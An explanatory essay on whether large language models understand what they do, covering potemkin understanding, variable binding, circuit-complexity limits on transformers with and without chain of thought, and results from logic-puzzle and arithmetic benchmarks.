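A school exam can test understanding with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question will expose the mistake. In a more recent attempt to detect hollow success, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this reasoning doesn't carry over to models, which may misunderstand things in ways no person would.

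"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation is still wrong. If models can have potemkin understanding, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model has understood the subject.

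To look for it, they asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. They then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it. The models gave a wrong example 40% of the time and failed 40% of the editing tasks, such as completing a haiku with a part missing. When deciding whether an example fits the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time. The published failure rate for this task is 55% because it uses a scale where guessing counts as 100%.

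GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say no person would give that combination of answers. By Chomsky's distinction, however, recognizing the mistake is evidence that GPT-4o had the rule and failed to apply it. Their framework does not allow for such slips, because f gives each example a fixed label and any wrong answer therefore counts as a wrong interpretation.

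The study also did not measure how people do on the same tasks. It gives examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept supposedly would not make, but no human error rate. Some of the questions were matters of judgment, such as whether a particular bias appeared in a Reddit post by someone asking if they were overreacting. People also have gaps like this. As Alexander's readers pointed out, many people who know what a bicycle is can't draw one that would work. Most of Knight and Leveson's programmers wrote code that passed every acceptance test but still had a fault.

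The researchers anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone, so they also required some correct classifications. They then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. The stronger keystone helped only a little. But the ten-question test is strict, since a model that is right 95% of the time passes it only about 60% of the time.

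In a second experiment, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was asked separately whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did far better, with 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini. Because this type of incoherence nearly disappeared in those models, the result suggests that it is not a difference in kind.

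A third measure complicates this. The models wrote new questions related to ones they had already answered correctly, answered them, and then graded their own answers. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this test, scoring 0.66 against 0.46, where higher is worse. The researchers call the result a lower bound on potemkins, since a model that rejects its own answer must have made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. This shows that the model made an error, but not that it misunderstood the subject. Part of the test asked models to write slightly incorrect answers and then catch them, which is a different skill from knowing the subject.

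All of these models are now old. The closest recent evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. Success on one version of an easy question is now a good sign of success on the others, at least for the best model. The weaker models in that test still had large gaps, so the warning about exams still applies to them.

### Variables and world models

Marcus wants the system to contain a world model, which he thinks GPT lacks. This is an internal record of things and their relations that the system can consult and update, for example to track where the keys are after somebody moves them. He also wants variables, which are slots that can hold anything, so that one rule covers every case.

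Copying is the simplest rule with a variable, since the output is the same as the input. Suppose we train a basic network to copy even numbers written in binary. They all end in 0, so the network learns to put 0 in the last place. Given an odd number, which ends in 1, it will usually still put a 0 there. A person who saw the same examples would probably conclude that the task was to copy. Training the network on more even numbers won't fix this, and neither will adding parameters alone.

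Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that a world model is itself a very deep pattern. In 2022, he supported this with interviews by the psychologist Alexander Luria in Soviet Uzbekistan. Luria told a peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what color the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Alexander concluded that people don't start out with abstract logic, but build it from weaker abilities if their culture practices it.

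The interviews are poor evidence of what people can do. The peasant may have understood the puzzle and seen no point in answering it. He added that he might believe an old man who had been there and seen a white bear, which is a sensible way to judge testimony. Still, Alexander and Marcus could both accept that people learn to use a world model, but disagree about whether a network can learn to do so without a special design.

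Researchers can now look inside language models for mechanisms like these. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that a model reading about a green square and a blue circle keeps track of which color belongs to which shape by attaching one internal marker to "green" and "square" and another to "blue" and "circle". When they altered the markers, the model's answers about what belonged together changed accordingly. They found this mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the two families they examined.

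These markers do much of what a variable does, since the same marker can link any color to any shape. Nobody designed them; they appeared in the larger models of each family. That counts against the idea that variables have to be built in by hand, and it is the best evidence so far that scale can produce a new mechanism as well as improve an old one. However, the work was on short texts and provides little evidence about models that draw.

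The markers also differ from the slots in an ordinary computer program, which are equally reliable whether there are three or three thousand. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, 2025) reported that models locate a bound item partly by its position in the text. As the number of items grows, this method becomes unreliable for the ones in the middle, and the models fall back on two others. In Oberauer's experiments, people also start mixing up which item goes with which as the lists get longer.

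To establish a difference in kind, a critic would need to show that the models lack a mechanism necessary for long interdependent prompts, and that more of the same resources would never produce it. Finding a different mechanism is not enough, since the Martians in Block's thought experiment have different mechanisms from ours and are as intelligent as we are. Existing evidence already counts against a difference in kind for simple binding, while there is no agreement on what would count as finding a full world model.

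### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to systems whose workings we know.

| System | Do more storage and computation raise its limit? | Does it have a rule with no built-in end? | How does it handle new cases? | Does it have variables? | Does it have a world model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | No | Yes, but a trivial one | Fills in a template | Yes | No |
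| Giant lookup table | Yes, until space runs out | No | It can't | No | No |
| Pocket calculator | Yes | Yes, for arithmetic | Calculates | Yes | No |
| Person without paper | They can't add any | Yes | Works them out | A few at a time | Yes |
| Person with paper | Yes | Yes | Works them out | As many as fit on the paper | Yes |

ELIZA has variables. It turns a sentence beginning with "you" into a question about "I" and carries over the rest, whatever it is. Since even a program that simple has variables, a critic who demands them must want something more.

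The calculator is a problem for anyone who relies on competence or general procedures to identify understanding. Its display may stop at eight digits, but its method of multiplying doesn't depend on that number, and an engineer can build the same calculator with eighty. It is a clear case of competence with limited performance, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. Its procedure is general only within arithmetic. People admire in each other something more like a large stock of procedures and the ability to choose among them, which may be close to what Block meant by richness.

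Human reasoning raises a problem for treating a fixed ceiling as a difference in kind. Without paper, the experts in Halford's study could not relate five variables at once, and nobody can enlarge their working memory. With paper, they can handle much larger problems by splitting them into pieces. If a fixed ceiling made a difference in kind, a person with paper would be a different kind of thinker from the same person without it. It is more natural to say that paper gives the same thinker more resources, but then we have to say the same of a model that has a place to write.

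Only the last column separates the person from all three machines, and we know least about how to measure it in a model.

### The million-constraint bet

The reader who bet $100 against the image generators of 2028 capped the test at a million constraints, or about one for every pixel in a common 1,024-by-1,024 image. Success at that level would be extraordinary. If a model's errors were independent, it would need an error rate of no more than about seven in ten million to have an even chance of meeting every constraint. GPT-5.5 left out about 1% of the words on Arize's 5,000-word list, more than 14,000 times that rate.

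The reader will therefore almost certainly win, but that would show only that one model has a limit. A person would fail the same test, even with a lot of checking. To test for a fixed ceiling, someone would have to give the best models from several years the same series of increasingly long prompts and see whether the length at which they fail stopped increasing.

The bet also can't rule out a model that only looks up stored answers. Another reader dismissed the bet as a restatement of Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. A third pointed out that it can't be one if the test stops at a million. With a cap, the number of possible prompts is finite, so an impossibly large lookup table could pass, just as Block's machine could pass an hour's conversation. A model could therefore meet the bet's terms without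 understanding anything.

Choosing the constraints is also difficult. If they were drawn at random, impossible sets would be common, as they were among Vasileva's writing rules, and a model shouldn't be penalized for failing those. The easiest way to get a million compatible constraints is to make a picture first and then describe it, but the description could be a list of independent facts about small regions. Satisfying it would test endurance but would barely test whether a model can handle constraints that depend on each other.

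The ban on separate checking models makes the reader's theory of inner "personalities" an assumption of the bet. That theory is a claim about mechanism, and the bet does not test it. If the ban were lifted and a generator with a thousand checkers passed, the reader could say that the checkers had supplied what was missing. If the generator failed without checkers, the failure would fit the reader's theory and an ordinary error rate equally well.

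It is also hard to tell in practice what the ban covers. Two copies of one model, one told to draw and the other told to check, have the same parameters. The same model could also draw and then check in a single run, and OpenAI's image model of April 2026 already has a mode that verifies its output. If that mode is allowed and the two copies are not, the bet depends on how a company arranges its software. If neither is allowed, the model has to draw an image that meets a million constraints without checking it.

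## What size cannot supply and reasoning steps can

Establishing a fixed ceiling requires a mathematical proof, and researchers have come close to one for transformers. This is the only part of the debate where "difference in kind" has a mathematical meaning. The theorems apply to a model that must answer without first writing anything down. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such model, however wide, can solve certain problems at every input length, and some of those problems become solvable once the model can write reasoning steps.

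### One pass through the prompt

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer as a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists at once. For each position, the layer compares that position's list with the lists at other positions, takes a weighted average of the information in them, and does a small calculation on the result. The comparing and averaging is called attention, and each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side. In a model that writes text, the update for a position can use only that position and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final position's list to choose the next token.

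The number of layers doesn't depend on the prompt. If a model has 100 layers, both the farmer prompt and the ten-thousand-word prompt go through all 100 before the first word of the answer. The longer prompt gets far more computation, since it has about 13,000 positions and each head makes roughly 85 million comparisons in every layer. But the model makes all of a layer's comparisons at once, so the number of steps that can each build on the one before is the same for both prompts. Similarly, a thousand clerks can count a town's ballots quickly, but they can't speed up a game of chess, because each move has to wait for the one before.

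### Shallow circuits

The theorems compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on ones and zeros. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs one when at least a given number of its inputs are ones. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve when, as the input gets longer, the depth stays constant and the size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

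Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a shallow circuit can do whatever a transformer can do in one pass. Their proof covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers, read n tokens, use numbers of O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n), and need only O(log n) memory for their internal calculations. Such transformers can solve only problems in logspace-uniform TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve. "Logspace-uniform" means that a single procedure, using little memory, can produce the right circuit for every input length. Without that condition, the circuit for each length could have the answers built into it.

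In the proof, a small block of gates can reproduce each calculation in a layer, and threshold gates can do the averaging over n positions. Stacking the blocks for 100 layers gives a deep circuit, but its depth does not increase with the length of the prompt.

TC⁰ includes counting, sorting, and multiplying numbers of any length. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models had trouble multiplying three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps, since some setting of the parameters could have done it.

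The assumption about precision is reasonable for a prompt of this size. Numbering 13,000 positions takes 14 bits, and models commonly use 16 or 32. If the precision stays constant while the prompt grows without limit, the model falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no threshold gates. A 1984 proof shows that these circuits can't decide whether more than half of their inputs are ones. So if a list can be any length, a model with constant precision can't always tell in one pass whether most of the shapes on it are squares, even if the model's width grows as a fixed power of the list's length.

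### The missing proof

Nobody has proved the corresponding limit for models whose precision grows with log n. Two larger classes matter here. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with O(log n) working memory, and P contains those that it can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The classes are nested:

AC⁰ ⊊ TC⁰ ⊆ L ⊆ P

The first step is proven to be a difference, but the others could turn out to be equalities. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ equals P. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller. If they are wrong, a fixed number of layers could be enough for everything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time.

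Even if this conjecture is false, transformers without reasoning steps cannot compute the permanent of every table of ones and zeros. If the table shows which animal can sit on which perch, its permanent is the number of ways to give every animal its own perch. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that the permanent lies outside the most strictly uniform version of TC⁰, and later proofs place these transformers inside that version. But no known algorithm computes the permanent in polynomial time, so reasoning steps may not help either.

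In November 2026, Anthropic proved a related result, VP ≠ VNP, and checked the proof by computer. The result means that algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that this is a major result but gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

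### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, it adds the token to its input and runs through all its layers again. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. "Chain of thought" is the common name for reasoning steps. The table below follows Kolaitis and Sengupta's summary of this and later work, and it covers models whose numbers have O(log n) bits.

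| Steps written for a prompt of n tokens | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in time n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can solve, given enough time and memory |

For a 13,000-token prompt, log n is about 14, so in theory a dozen or so reasoning steps add almost nothing to what a model can compute, while reasoning as long as the prompt adds a lot. The exact match with P assumes a slightly idealized design in which attention goes equally to the positions that match best. Real models spread attention more smoothly.

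Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in about T written steps, even with constant precision. The transformer can write the value of one gate at a time, each time looking up the earlier values that the gate depends on and doing one small operation on them. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on serial tasks, such as combining a long series of rearrangements. Writing out the partial results made the models much more accurate, especially those with few layers.

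### The key, the parrot and the fox

Suppose a parrot is on the piano on the first page of a prompt. On a page in the middle, the fox moves to the window and the parrot flies to its shoulder. The last page says that "the key is where the parrot was before the fox moved". To locate the key, a reader has to find the fox's move and work out that the parrot was on the piano before it. If a letter is where the key is, and a glove is where the letter is, the reader has to trace the glove back through the letter and the key to locate it.

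Leaving out the movements, let f(x) be the object that the sentence about x refers to. Following k references from the glove then means applying f k times, starting with the glove. The obvious way to do this in one pass is to follow one reference per layer. The model looks up what the glove refers to in one layer, what the letter refers to in the next, and so on. With this method, a model with 100 layers could follow at most 100 references.

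A faster method doubles the distance with each layer. For every sentence, one layer looks up the sentence it refers to and copies that sentence's reference, so each sentence now points two links ahead. The next layer extends this to four links, and the one after that to eight.

| References in the chain | Layers at one link each | Layers with doubling | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
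| 30 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

With doubling, 100 layers could in principle follow a longer chain than any prompt could hold. But the method depends on the order of the sentences. When a model that writes text processes a sentence about the letter, it can't use a later sentence about the key. It could connect the two when it processes the later sentence, but if hundreds of objects refer to the key, it may not have room there to keep track of them all. The model might then have to follow the chain one link per layer.

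*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) contains a proof based on this problem, which treats each layer as one round of messages between parts of the prompt. A message can hold 2Hdp bits, where H is the number of heads, d the length of each list of numbers, and p the number of bits per number. The proof shows that for any fixed number of layers L, a model can't do a certain task that combines L functions in sequence unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length. It doesn't assume that TC⁰ and P are different.

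An earlier proof, by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), shows that a single layer can't reliably combine even two references if there are enough objects. The layer has to pass on information about what every object refers to before it has determined which object matters. For n objects, that takes about n log₂ n bits. A layer with 100 heads that each pass on 128 16-bit numbers can carry 204,800 bits, enough for nearly 15,000 objects. The imagined prompt has fewer words than that, so it couldn't contain enough objects to reach the limit for a layer of this size. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, so the problem isn't limited to attention.

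Writing out steps makes it practical for a model to follow a chain one link at a time. The model writes that the glove is where the letter is, then that the letter is where the key is, and so on. Each line needs only one lookup, so the same layers can handle a chain of any length that fits in the context window. But the model can make a mistake on any line, so longer chains are more likely to go wrong, even when mistakes are rare.

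Following a chain of references is fairly easy for a serial problem, because a computer has to remember only the current object and how many links remain. This puts the problem in L. Other problems in P have no known shortcut like doubling. For example, a prompt might contain hundreds of rules such as "if the fox is at the window and the raven is asleep, the parrot has the key". Deciding whether all such rules can hold together is called Horn satisfiability. One conclusion can depend on several others, each of which depends on more. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve Horn satisfiability in one pass at every prompt length, TC⁰ would equal P.

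### Turing's clerk

In 1936, Alan Turing analyzed calculation by imagining a clerk who works on paper divided into squares. The clerk has a finite number of states of mind and can see only a few squares at a time. A fixed rule tells the clerk what to write, where to look next and which state of mind to enter. Turing argued that a clerk like this could carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure. Harder calculations need more paper and time, but the clerk doesn't need more states of mind.

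A transformer with unlimited reasoning steps can imitate this clerk, even though it can't change what it has already written. It logs every symbol the clerk writes and every move left or right. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how the model can use this log to determine what is on the current square. It adds up the moves to get the clerk's position, finds the last time the clerk was there, and reads what the clerk wrote. Suppose the clerk writes A on square 0 and moves right, writes B on square 1 and moves right, then writes C on square 2 and moves left. Two moves right and one left put the clerk on square 1, where the latest entry is B. The model needs no extra layers to do this as the log gets longer.

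Size still matters despite the theorem, because a model needs a rule for using its reasoning steps, and that rule has to be in its parameters. If the parameters are good enough to carry out each step, more steps can extend what the model can do.

Alexander's working-memory analogy needs qualifying, because people and models have different limits. People without paper can think for an hour, one step after another, but they have very little room to store the results. A model that answers in one pass has plenty of room, since the whole prompt stays available and every position has its own list of numbers, but it can take few consecutive steps. Writing helps people by giving them somewhere to store results, while it helps the model by allowing more steps.

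### Width and steps are not interchangeable

A developer can enlarge a model by widening its layers, which lets it do more at once, or by adding more of them. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a model with O(log n)-bit numbers stays in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a fixed power of the prompt length. Exponential growth in width would remove this limit, but only because the model could then store an answer to every possible prompt, like Block's table. More layers allow more consecutive operations, but the developer has to choose the number of layers before seeing the prompt. By writing 1,000 tokens, a 100-layer model can perform 100,000 layers of computation in sequence.

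Running many independent attempts acts more like adding width. A hundred attempts use a hundred times as much computation as one, but they can all run at the same time, and a vote on a yes-or-no answer needs only one threshold gate. A vote among one-pass answers therefore stays in TC⁰, though it can still correct random mistakes, which these theorems don't cover. To get past TC⁰, the model has to use the result of one step in the next.

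A model can also take reasoning steps internally, without writing them in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers before they write anything. Without random choices, a looped model can do whatever a model with written reasoning can do in the same number of rounds, and with about log n rounds, it can do more. This may be because a looped model can double the distance it follows along a chain of references in each round, while a model with written reasoning names one object at a time.

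*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, so progress in AI will require more consecutive computation as well as more parallel computation. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) suggests that repeatedly improving code and fixing its bugs may be work of this type. It also explains that developers tend to avoid serial designs because today's chips are built for parallel work and perform close to their worst when each small operation has to wait for the one before it.

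*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also includes a theorem about diffusion models, which produce a picture by adjusting it many times. If the network has a fixed depth, extra adjustments don't let a well-trained diffusion model solve inherently serial problems, even though the adjustments happen one after another. The theorem applies only when the output stays the same size as the problem grows, which seems to fit a picture of fixed size drawn from longer and longer prompts. If the theorem does apply, planning the scene in words first adds something that more adjustments would not.

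Width helps a model check a proposed arrangement of 1,000 objects in a scene. The model can check all 499,500 pairs for clashes at once, because no check depends on another. Finding an arrangement is harder and better suited to reasoning steps, because each placement limits the later ones and a bad early choice may become obvious only much later.

In the worst case, even reasoning steps aren't enough for this. A prompt can encode propositional satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of making yes-or-no choices so that every condition on a list holds. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A model that takes a polynomial number of reasoning steps can solve only problems in P. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no such model can satisfy every prompt that has a solution. A person with paper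 couldn't do it in a reasonable time either, assuming people can't solve problems in polynomial time that computers can't. Computational Complexity describes a proof that P ≠ NP as still far out of reach, but Alexander's remark that a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt is probably false for some prompts, even if the person makes no mistakes.

### What the theorems leave open

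The limits apply as the prompt length n grows without bound, but real prompts are finite. If prompts have a maximum length, an enormous circuit of fixed depth could store all the answers, so the theorems don't give a length at which a particular model must fail. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve hard problems when n is small. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* calls its results "mere warnings" but adds that computational difficulties often begin at fairly small sizes.

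The theorems are also about worst cases and exact answers, so a method that is right on almost every input still counts as a failure. People who write ten thousand words about a picture usually have in mind a picture that could exist, and they tend to describe related objects together. Their prompts are probably much easier than the hardest ones of the same length. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that typical cases may have parallel solutions and calls for benchmarks that vary the ratio of serial to parallel computation.

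The impossibility results apply to trained models too, because training can't find a setting of the parameters that solves a problem if none exists. The results for reasoning steps show only that a suitable setting exists, which doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A model may have enough layers to follow a chain by repeatedly doubling the number of links it covers, and enough room to write out every link, and still not have learned either method.

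### From short problems to long ones

The easiest way to test whether training finds a general method is to give a model short problems and then longer ones of the same type. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil and colleagues did this with tasks such as tracking the values of variables through a series of assignments. Models fine-tuned on short problems did badly on longer ones, and using larger models did not fix this. Results improved dramatically when the researchers instead gave a pretrained model a few worked examples in the prompt and had it write out its steps.

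Changing a model's design can also help. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a label showing its place in the number. Models trained on additions of up to 20 digits reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions. Ordinary transformers were already expressive enough for the task, but the labels made it easier for training to find a method that worked on longer numbers.

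*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) examines which tasks idealized models can do if their rules stay the same as the input gets longer. Suppose a text has two halves of N symbols each. These models can use only about log N bits of information from the first half when they process the second. Checking whether the halves are identical takes about N bits, so the models can't do it at every length. If the text becomes a thousand times longer, the check requires a thousand times as much information, while the amount the models can use might only double.

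Reasoning steps could help when a model compares a long answer with a long prompt. The model could compare them one line at a time and write down each result, which would keep every comparison short. But it would first have to learn a way to keep its place that still works on texts longer than any it saw in training.

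## Whether bigger models and longer reasoning solve harder dependencies

Puzzles are a good test of whether trained models have learned methods that keep working as problems grow. A researcher can add dependencies gradually, check every answer with a program, and see where accuracy drops to almost zero. A larger model or longer reasoning might move that point, make the decline before it more gradual, or change nothing.

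### A puzzle with six clues

In a logic-grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle, the solver works out who lives where from clues that fit together in only one way. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of these by computer. One small example has three houses in a row, where Eric, Peter and Arnold live. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

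1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

No single clue places anyone in a house. But clue 4 rules out the first house for the milk drinker, because nobody lives to the left of it, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric drinks the milk, so he must live in the third house, and the cook lives in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house, so he is the cook, and he drinks water. Peter lives in the first house and drinks tea. He isn't the photographer, so he must be the gardener, and Eric is the photographer.

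With N houses and M attributes, such as name, drink and hobby, there are (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid. This puzzle has 6³ = 216, and one with six houses and six attributes has about 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by counting conflicts, the times a standard solver called Z3 reached a contradiction and had to back up.

### Fifty times the parameters or ten times the reasoning

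The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which each model filled in the whole grid correctly. Small puzzles have fewer than 1,000 possible grids, medium ones fewer than a million, large ones fewer than ten billion, and extra-large ones more than that.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
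| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |

The largest of the Llama models has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. It solved small puzzles twice as often and medium ones noticeably more often, but did almost no better on larger ones. The added parameters only slightly increased the puzzle size at which the success rate collapsed.

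Reasoning raised accuracy much more. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote an average of 5,346 reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote 544 tokens, and o1-preview solved 59.5% of the large puzzles, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had also trained o1-preview to reason at length, so the number of tokens was not the only difference. Lin and colleagues also ran the o1 models three times and kept the best result, which favors them a little.

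GPT-4o also got 128 separate attempts at each puzzle, which took about 70,000 tokens. Even when a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct, GPT-4o solved only 49% of the large puzzles. o1-preview did better on these with about a thirteenth of the tokens. On medium puzzles, GPT-4o's many short attempts did slightly better than o1-preview's single long one. These results fit the theory that separate attempts can't replace consecutive steps, although the two models' different training could also explain them.

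o1-preview spent roughly 400 reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its token use leveled off on harder puzzles, those with more than about 30. Lin and colleagues suggest it had reached the most reasoning it could do at its size. The full o1 model later solved more than twice as many of the extra-large puzzles, so the limit was not fixed for models of this type.

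### Grid puzzles in 2026

As of June 2026, the best score on the ZebraLogic leaderboard was 91.7%, achieved by o3-mini at high reasoning effort, according to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably includes few newer models, and the best current models would likely score higher. Skaisgiris and colleagues reached 97.9% by using a model of only 24 billion parameters to translate the clues and an ordinary program to search for the solution.

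Skaisgiris and colleagues also made 400 harder puzzles, with up to eight houses, ten attributes and 10⁴⁶ possible grids. Without the solving program, none of their small models solved more than 1.25% of these, even with up to 30,720 tokens per answer. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, ran out of tokens on every puzzle before it gave an answer, so the results don't show whether it could have solved any with more tokens. They did not test the leading models of 2026 on these puzzles.

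Irrelevant clues, or red herrings, can also make a puzzle harder without enlarging the grid. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved 42% of puzzles with four houses, five attributes and five red herrings. At the same reasoning effort, it solved 88% of the large ZebraLogic puzzles, a group that includes this size. The red herrings lowered its success rate by about 15 percentage points, so the new puzzles must also have been harder in some other way.

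### More operations and more related text

Grid puzzles don't separate the number of dependencies from the amount of text very well. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞*, wrote a program that varies the two independently in school arithmetic problems. It builds a graph of quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos, then describes the graph in words. A problem's difficulty is the smallest number of operations needed to reach the answer. To lengthen a problem, the program adds quantities that depend on the original ones but don't affect the answer.

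The results below are for the hardest type of problem, without added text.

| Model | Operations at which accuracy falls below 50% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | more than 130 |

In each of the first two families, the larger model has about nine or ten times as many parameters and can handle two and a half to three times as many operations. Its accuracy also declines slightly more gradually, but most of the benefit comes from the decline starting later. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 50% to 10% accuracy over 11 operations, and the 70B model does so over 15. Accuracy closely followed an S-shaped curve in every model for which Zhou and colleagues show a fit, including one trained to reason.

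DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share the same underlying model, but R1 also had training in long reasoning, and it handled four times as many operations as V3. Neither family gained as much from a roughly tenfold increase in size. R1 also used more computation on every answer, whereas a larger model needs more both to train and to run.

Models did much worse when text was added to the problems. Zhou and colleagues scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, so a model that stays accurate over more operations gets a higher score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3,606 without added text, 935 with problems of 8,000 tokens, and 314 at 32,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2,842, 1,182 and 813 under the same conditions. Padding about green grass and blue sky had mattered little in the counting experiments because it was obviously irrelevant. Here the added text looks like part of the problem. Nearly every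 sentence in a ten-thousand-word description of one picture would also look relevant.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are too old to show the current limit. Zhou and colleagues also left reasoning models out of the long versions because running them was too slow or expensive. The experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have made the added text less harmful.

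### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that longer reasoning has a hard limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.

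On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, the models wrote less, though they usually had much of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

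Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the test. Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got zero for not solving them. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit in the space allowed for an answer, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

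Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. His point about length is weaker. He estimated ten tokens a move, which makes 64,000 tokens enough for 12 disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically came around move 40. The short program shows that a model knows a famous method, but not that it can carry out the steps.

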